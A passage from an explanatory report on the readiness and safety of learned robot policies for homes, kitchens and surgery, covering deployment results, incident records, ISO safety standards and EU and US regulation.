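Figure's other household videos feature similar tasks. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* includes spraying and wiping a surface, scooping blocks into a bin and tossing a pillow into place. In *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots hang up clothes and reset a bedroom in under two minutes. These tasks require difficult coordination, and they suit a demonstration partly because a mistake would do little harm. Draining boiling pasta or washing a chef's knife would better test whether a robot belongs in a kitchen.

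### Physical Intelligence's homes and laundry

The American start-up Physical Intelligence developed π0.5, the VLA used in *RISE*. In one of the company's tests, a mobile robot with arms worked in the kitchen of a home that was not in the training data. It was instructed to close the cabinets, put items in a drawer, wipe up a spill and place dishes in the sink. Because it included a spill and dishes, this test was closer to ordinary kitchen work than folding towels is.

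The company's newer model handles more varied situations. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that it can follow instructions absent from its training data, operate unfamiliar kitchen appliances and fold laundry with a robot that had no folding data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains that the model recombines skills it has learned. The researchers describe this as an early sign, not a finished ability.

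During training, π0.7 also received generated images of intermediate goals, such as a picture of how the scene should look after the next step. The policy uses these images as part of its instructions and does not practise inside a generated world, so this is not training in imagination.

Physical Intelligence uses reinforcement learning, but with the robot's own experience. A March 2026 post in the company's research list describes making a policy faster at precise tasks with a few hours of data. Another describes a memory that allows tasks longer than ten minutes, which most kitchen jobs would require.

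Physical Intelligence says its models run Weave Robotics' robots, which fold clothes for paying customers in laundromats and homes, with remote specialists intervening when necessary. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the robot at one business, Sea Breeze Cleaners, ran autonomously 92% of the time, a figure that comes from a co-founder of Physical Intelligence.

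The other 8% would amount to about 38 minutes in an eight-hour day, so in theory one specialist could look after 12 such robots. But the percentage does not show how long the robot can work unattended. In a home, if the 38 minutes were one long rescue, the owner might be able to go out for most of the day. If they were split into 77 half-minute corrections, the robot would need a remote operator's help roughly every six minutes.

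### NEO and its remote operators

NEO, a humanoid robot from 1X Technologies, is meant for homes. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, and has a soft body in a knitted suit. In October 2025 a reporter from The Wall Street Journal spent a day with it at the company's headquarters. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything NEO did.

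Even with a person in control, NEO was slow. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, according to Dobré noviny's *Naloží umývačku riadu a poskladá bielizeň*. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that it also nearly fell while closing the dishwasher.

NEO nearly fell and struggled with a dishwasher door even though a person was controlling it, which complicates the common view that household robots are held back by a lack of intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence argues that intelligence has always been the bottleneck, because robots under human remote control could clean an entire house more than a decade ago. Part of NEO's trouble may lie in its balance, or in how little an operator can feel through a headset, and a better policy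 would not necessarily fix either.

The test provides no evidence about how well NEO's own software works, because the operator made the decisions. That software includes Redwood, a model that controls walking and hand movements together. Early customers are due to get a robot that does only basic chores on its own, with cooking blocked at first. For unfamiliar tasks, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely. The robot also learns from these sessions, which are demonstrations rather than practice in imagination.

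1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that NEO will do most tasks autonomously later in 2026, though not very well at first. Counting remote takeovers per hour in customers' homes would test this claim. For comparison, a person controlled NEO for every task in the Journal's test.

NEO's artificial tendons limit the force it can exert by accident. This helps protect people, but a force that only bumps an adult can still break a wine glass. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes hands for NEO with touch sensing and force control, the kind of hardware that helped in the experiments on fragile objects, but cautions that good hands still need reliable autonomy.

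### Restaurant kitchens

A restaurant can avoid much of a home's variety by buying a machine built for one job. A drinks dispenser, for example, fills the same cups to the same level behind a guard, and engineers can program its movements by hand. Such a machine could build up a long and reliable record, but that record would be almost no evidence of how well a general robot could take used glasses off a tray while a worker reaches past it. Laboratory tests of cooking and sink tasks don't provide that evidence either. World-Gymnast's eggplant task, for instance, used the sink of a toy kitchen.

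Speed also matters more in a restaurant than in a home. Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, which is a problem for a restaurant that needs its glasses back during the dinner rush. It hardly matters to a household whose robot tidies up while everyone is out, although nobody is then there to notice a broken glass or a leaking bottle.

### Counting what breaks

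None of these headline results would reliably reveal damage.

| Test | Objects | What the result measures | When damage would affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 in 30 homes | Toys, towels, bedding | Whole tasks completed | If it prevented completion or made a person step in |
| Helix 02 dishwasher video | Dishes | One uninterrupted run | If the company chose not to publish the run |
| Laundry at Sea Breeze Cleaners | Clothes | Share of time without help | If a specialist took over |
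| The Journal's day with NEO | A bottle, clothes, items for a dishwasher | Time taken and who was in control | If the reporter mentioned it |

Figure AI could test for breakage with few changes to its own trials, which included 140 attempts at tidying and involved almost 2,000 toys. If the robot instead cleared that many glasses and plates in 30 unfamiliar kitchens, and an inspector checked each item for chips, finding no damage would rule out a breakage rate above about 1 in 650.

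Even losing 1 item in 650 would fall short of what many families expect. A household that loads 30 items a day, or about 11,000 a year, would lose about 17 of them.

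## Accident reports and the legal requirements for safety

Most kitchen breakages never enter official records. An American employer must report a work accident to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration only if someone dies, is admitted to hospital as an in-patient, has an amputation or loses an eye. Makers of medical devices must report more to their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they recurred. Public records therefore contain a lot about surgical equipment, which rarely uses learned policies, and very little about robots that handle dishes.

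### Injuries in sinus surgery

The best-documented cases concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, the company that sold it, added machine learning that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, counts eight reports to the FDA in the roughly three years before the change (seven of malfunctions and one of an injury) and at least 100 since.

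The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allege that TruDi gave the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. In one case cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from the patient's nose, in another the surgeon punctured the base of the skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25. This increase alone doesn't show that the new software is less safe, because nobody has published the number of operations in each period. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation may not have changed. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and it warns that reports alone cannot establish a cause.

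Both stroke patients are suing in Texas. One of them alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Reuters could not check this claim because a court order covers the supporting documents. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no credible evidence connects TruDi or its AI with the injuries. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, so the two cases are not enough to separate the effect of the software from that of the surgeon's technique or the patients' anatomy.

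Records for other devices are just as hard to interpret. Reuters found 1,401 reports about products on the FDA's list of devices that use AI, but only 115 mention a problem with software, algorithms or programming. Medtronic, which makes heart monitors, reviewed 16 reports of missed abnormal rhythms or pauses and concluded its device had missed only one. Recalls are stronger evidence that something was wrong, but they don't show that the AI was at fault. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. According to Tuoi Tre News, that is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

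With TruDi, a surgeon rather than a policy moves the instrument, and the surgeon can in principle notice when the position shown on the screen doesn't match the anatomy. A robot that relied on the same position estimate would need another way to detect the mismatch.

### The suit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company fired him for warning that its humanoid robots could seriously injure people.

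The blog post *'Skull-Cracking Force'* describes Gruendel's complaint in detail. He alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. He says a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash 0.64 centimetres deep and narrowly missing an employee. Another robot allegedly came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. He also claims that the company dropped a certification for the emergency stop and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance.

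Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports that Figure AI told CNBC it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says the company gave him a raise and a good review only weeks before dismissing him, and attributed the dismissal to a change in business direction. He is seeking damages and a jury trial. Particle News' *Melania Trump Debuts Figure AI Humanoid at White House Education Summit* still described the suit as pending and disputed in spring 2026, and no ruling or settlement has come to light since.

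Even a verdict might not settle how dangerous the robots are. The claims are for retaliation and wrongful dismissal, and California's whistleblower law protects employees who had reasonable cause to believe they were reporting a violation. A jury could find for Gruendel without deciding whether he was right about the robots, or find against him because it accepted the company's account of his performance.

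The allegations also concern different kinds of fault. An impact test measures what the motors and limbs can do, regardless of the policy controlling them. Dropping a certification is a management decision. Only the refrigerator incident and the near-kick might be policy errors, and it is unclear from published accounts of the complaint whether a learned policy, a conventional controller or a motor failed.

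### Sorting the causes

One official finding about a machine that made its own decisions concerns a driverless car operated by Cruise. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car moved towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Staying still would have been safer than this programmed response. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars the following month.

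The public mostly learns about incidents in restaurants and homes from video clips, without the logs that could show whether a joint, an operator or a policy failed. The table adds two better-documented faults from the deployments of Figure 02 and NEO.

| Case | Harm | What is known of the cause | How the system learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruDi | Injuries to at least 10 people, according to unconfirmed reports | Disputed | Machine learning to identify anatomy, while the surgeon moved the instruments |
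| Figure AI's robot and the refrigerator | Property damage and a near miss, as alleged | A "malfunction" of unknown type | Unknown for this robot, though the company's Helix models learn largely from people |
| Figure 02 at BMW | Forearm failures, with no reported injury | Hardware | Learned motions, which did not cause the fault |
| NEO closing a dishwasher | A near fall | The operator, the balance control or both | A person chose the movements |
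| Cruise's driverless car | Serious injury | Software that misread a collision | No public account of training mainly in imagination |

None of these cases involves a policy known to have trained in imagination. This offers little reassurance, because few such robots are at work and no one publishes their total hours. If they had worked 1,000 hours in total without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as one accident every 333 hours. Investigators could also overlook a relevant case, because American accident forms have no question about how a policy was trained.

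### How hard a robot may touch a person

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, appeared in a new edition in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as its maker sells it. Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the objects it handles and the people nearby. This division matters because an arm that is harmless when empty can be dangerous when holding a broken glass.

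The new edition incorporated the contact limits of an earlier document, ISO/TS 15066, which gave a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each part of the body. The limits are near the point at which contact begins to hurt. For a hand, the limit is 140 newtons if the robot clamps it against something, and 280 newtons for a brief knock from which the hand can recoil. Designers must prevent contact with the head wherever reasonably practicable.

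A simple collision model turns the limit for a brief knock into a speed limit:

F = v√(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.

Here F is the peak force, v is the speed at which the robot approaches the hand, k is the stiffness of the hand, and m_H and m_R are the masses of the hand and of the moving part of the robot. ISO/TS 15066 sets the hand's mass at 0.6 kg and its stiffness at 75,000 newtons per metre. If the glass robot's arm has an effective mass of 5 kg, each metre per second of speed adds about 200 newtons, so the arm may move at up to 1.4 metres per second near a free hand. This calculation covers only force, and the pressure limit can be stricter because the rim of a glass or the wire of a rack concentrates the force on a small area.

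Force in this model is proportional to speed. If Gruendel's figure of 20 times the pain threshold is correct, a robot like the one he describes would have to move at less than a twentieth of the test speed to stay below that threshold, unless engineers padded it or made its limbs lighter.

A robot doesn't have to meet the contact limits if it stops before anyone reaches it, but this takes space. Engineers commonly assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second. If the arm needs 0.4 seconds to detect the person and stop, the person covers 0.64 metres, and the arm's own movement and the sensor's errors add to the distance needed. A worker straightening a glass in the rack is far closer than that, so the glass robot would have to either stop whenever someone helped it or move gently enough to meet the contact limits.

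None of these contact limits protects crockery, so a robot could comply with all of them and still chip glasses. The 140 newtons allowed on a clamped hand is almost 80 times the force that breaks a snack chip.

### Performance levels

A force limit protects a worker only if the mechanism that enforces it works. Standards therefore grade safety functions, such as a protective stop or a speed limit, by how often they may fail dangerously. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect someone when needed. ISO 13849-1 defines five performance levels, from a to e. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 1 million to 10 million hours.

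Testing a learned policy to that standard would take impractically long. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous failures is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, a company would need about 3 million hours without one. A thousand robots running day and night would take 125 days to reach that total, and any retraining could invalidate the result. Figure 02 ran for 1,250 hours at BMW, about 1/2,400 of the time required.

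Engineers reach level d differently, by building the safety function from a few simple parts, such as a laser scanner, a safety controller and a switch that cuts power to the motors. They calculate the failure rate of the whole from the known failure rates of the parts, and duplicate channels and automatic self-tests lower the result. Component failure rates don't capture programming mistakes, so the standard also sets rules for specifying, writing and checking the software.

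A neural network does not fit this method. Whether it recognises a hand depends on what it encounters, not on a component with a known failure rate. Two copies of the network in separate channels would make the same error. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses how developers might use AI in safety functions, but it is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that a product could be certified against.

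With a separate safety function, the policy can be much less reliable than level d requires. Suppose the policy moves the arm towards a worker's hand once an hour and the protective stop fails dangerously once in a million hours. The stop halts every such movement until it fails, and then the next one causes an accident, which reveals the fault. Accidents of this kind therefore happen about once in a million hours, however often the policy errs. This calculation applies only to hazards that the stop can detect and that stopping removes.

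The limits of this arrangement are clearest when the danger comes from the task itself. A scanner can detect a person's leg but not a chipped glass in the dishwasher rack. A hospital delivery robot could have a level-d stop and still bring the wrong medicine on every trip. The engineer's risk assessment should still cover shards and wrong deliveries, but preventing them requires other measures, such as inspecting the glasses or having a nurse check the barcode. If the same learned model both picked and checked the medicine, one mistake could make both steps fail.

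### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

Cutting the motors' power is a useful last resort for an arm bolted to a counter, but it may make a walking robot collapse on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that must actively balance, whether on legs or wheels. According to BSI, the British standards body, its backers proposed it because ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, does not apply in industrial settings.

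In June 2026, ISO listed the new standard as a committee draft open for consultation, with a second part on complete installations to follow. DIN, the German standards body, lists a planned European version, on which work began in January 2026. Until a final version appears, a company can follow the draft but cannot claim to meet a published standard.

The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out household robots, surgical robots, and robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. A restaurant kitchen closed to diners might fit the definition of an industrial environment, but the draft doesn't cover hazards related to specific hygiene requirements, which could matter wherever a robot handles food or tableware.

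A robot in a home or a shop would come under ISO 13482. In June 2026, a replacement for the 2014 edition was in the approval phase. The new edition addresses physical contact between people and service robots and adds guidance on functional safety, the field that includes performance levels.

### European law

Standards are usually voluntary. In the European Union, if a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer can also prove compliance in other ways.

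#### Machinery

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Before selling a robot, the manufacturer must assess its risks, reduce them, compile a technical file and declare that the robot conforms. For machines with some autonomy, the risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as their behaviour changes in foreseeable ways. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer must also make it possible to record the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and keep those data for a year.

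The manufacturer can usually assess conformity itself if it applies suitable standards, but it must bring in an independent body if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This wording clearly covers a safety filter that keeps learning during use, but it is debatable whether it covers one that engineers freeze before sale. A latent safety filter used as the robot's official safety function could need outside assessment, while a conventional force cap on a robot running the same learned policy would not trigger this rule. This gives manufacturers another reason to keep the safety function separate from the learned policy.

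Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification counts as substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require further protection. A restaurant that retrained its glass-handling robot to carry knives could therefore take on those duties. Planned weekly updates from the manufacturer may not count as substantial modifications, but the manufacturer still has to ensure that the updated robots meet the legal requirements for safety.

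#### Liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and counts software as a product. A court deciding whether a robot was defective must consider how the robot's ability to keep learning after sale affects it. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control, or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety.

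The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, which would be difficult with a large neural network. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must also presume it. The company can rebut either presumption.

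Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and property used exclusively for professional purposes is excluded. A household could therefore seek compensation for a wine glass that a defective robot broke, but a restaurant would have to rely on its contract or on other national law. A diner or worker cut by a shard could claim whether the injury happened in a home or a restaurant.

A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect. That defence looks weak for a robot whose world model omitted breakage, because researchers have published evidence that models trained without examples of failure mispredict failures, and a test with real drinking glasses would expose the problem.

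#### The AI Act

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will take effect later than lawmakers first planned. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and test for accuracy and robustness.

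Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI in machinery is high-risk if machinery law requires an independent assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. A glass robot that relied on a self-evolving safety filter would be high-risk, but one with a learned policy and a conventional protective stop might not be. Lawmakers disputed the overlap with machinery law while negotiating the 2026 amendments, so manufacturers would need to check the amended annexes to know whether both sets of duties apply. A surgical robot that acts on its own would normally need an independent assessment under medical-device law.

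### Medical devices that change after approval

A surgical policy improves with new data, but American law normally requires a new FDA submission before a company makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, companies have been able to ask for advance approval of changes through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance, first finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

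For a robot that clips the gallbladder's duct and artery, the company might plan to retrain the policy every six months on new demonstrations. The protocol would set the number of unseen organs in the test, the maximum number of misplaced clips and what happens if the new version fails. An update that passed could go into use without another submission. Extending the robot to appendix removal would probably change its intended use and so fall outside the plan.

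The first approval may involve less testing than a patient would expect. Alexander Everhart of Washington University told Reuters that most AI devices do not have to be tested on patients before they are sold in the United States, because their makers can compare them with devices already authorised, including ones without AI. A robot that cuts tissue without a surgeon's control would have no close predecessor, so it would probably face a more demanding review. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 people in a key unit for assessing AI left or lost their jobs in early 2025.

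### Evidence from simulation

No regulator is known to have accepted a world model's predictions in place of physical tests of a robot. Some accept evidence from other kinds of simulation. The FDA's 2023 guidance on computational modelling explains how a company can establish the credibility of a simulation based on physics or other known mechanisms. The more a decision depends on the simulation, and the worse the consequences of a wrong decision, the stronger the company's validation must be. The guidance does not cover models that consist only of machine learning. A company may still submit a world model's results, but it cannot use this guidance to establish their credibility.

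Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, also allows virtual tests. The manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible, partly by comparing their results with those of physical tests. This is the closest precedent for robots, although it doesn't specifically endorse learned simulators. The Machinery Regulation has no comparable procedure for world models. A manufacturer could include imagined trials in its technical file, but would have to persuade an assessor that they were relevant.

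It would be hard to persuade an assessor with current evidence. Cosmos-Surg-dVRK overestimated success rates by 14 percentage points on average, and tests of that kind provide almost no evidence about rare injuries. An assessor would need to know how often the model misses each hazard, and measuring that requires physical examples of the hazard or a convincing substitute.

Imagined trials may be stronger evidence against a manufacturer than in its favour. When Google DeepMind used the video model Veo to search for unsafe behaviour, the model correctly predicted that a robot would touch a person's hand while reaching for a block. If a company obtained such a prediction, sold the robot unchanged and was later sued over the predicted injury, a European court could order it to disclose the video.
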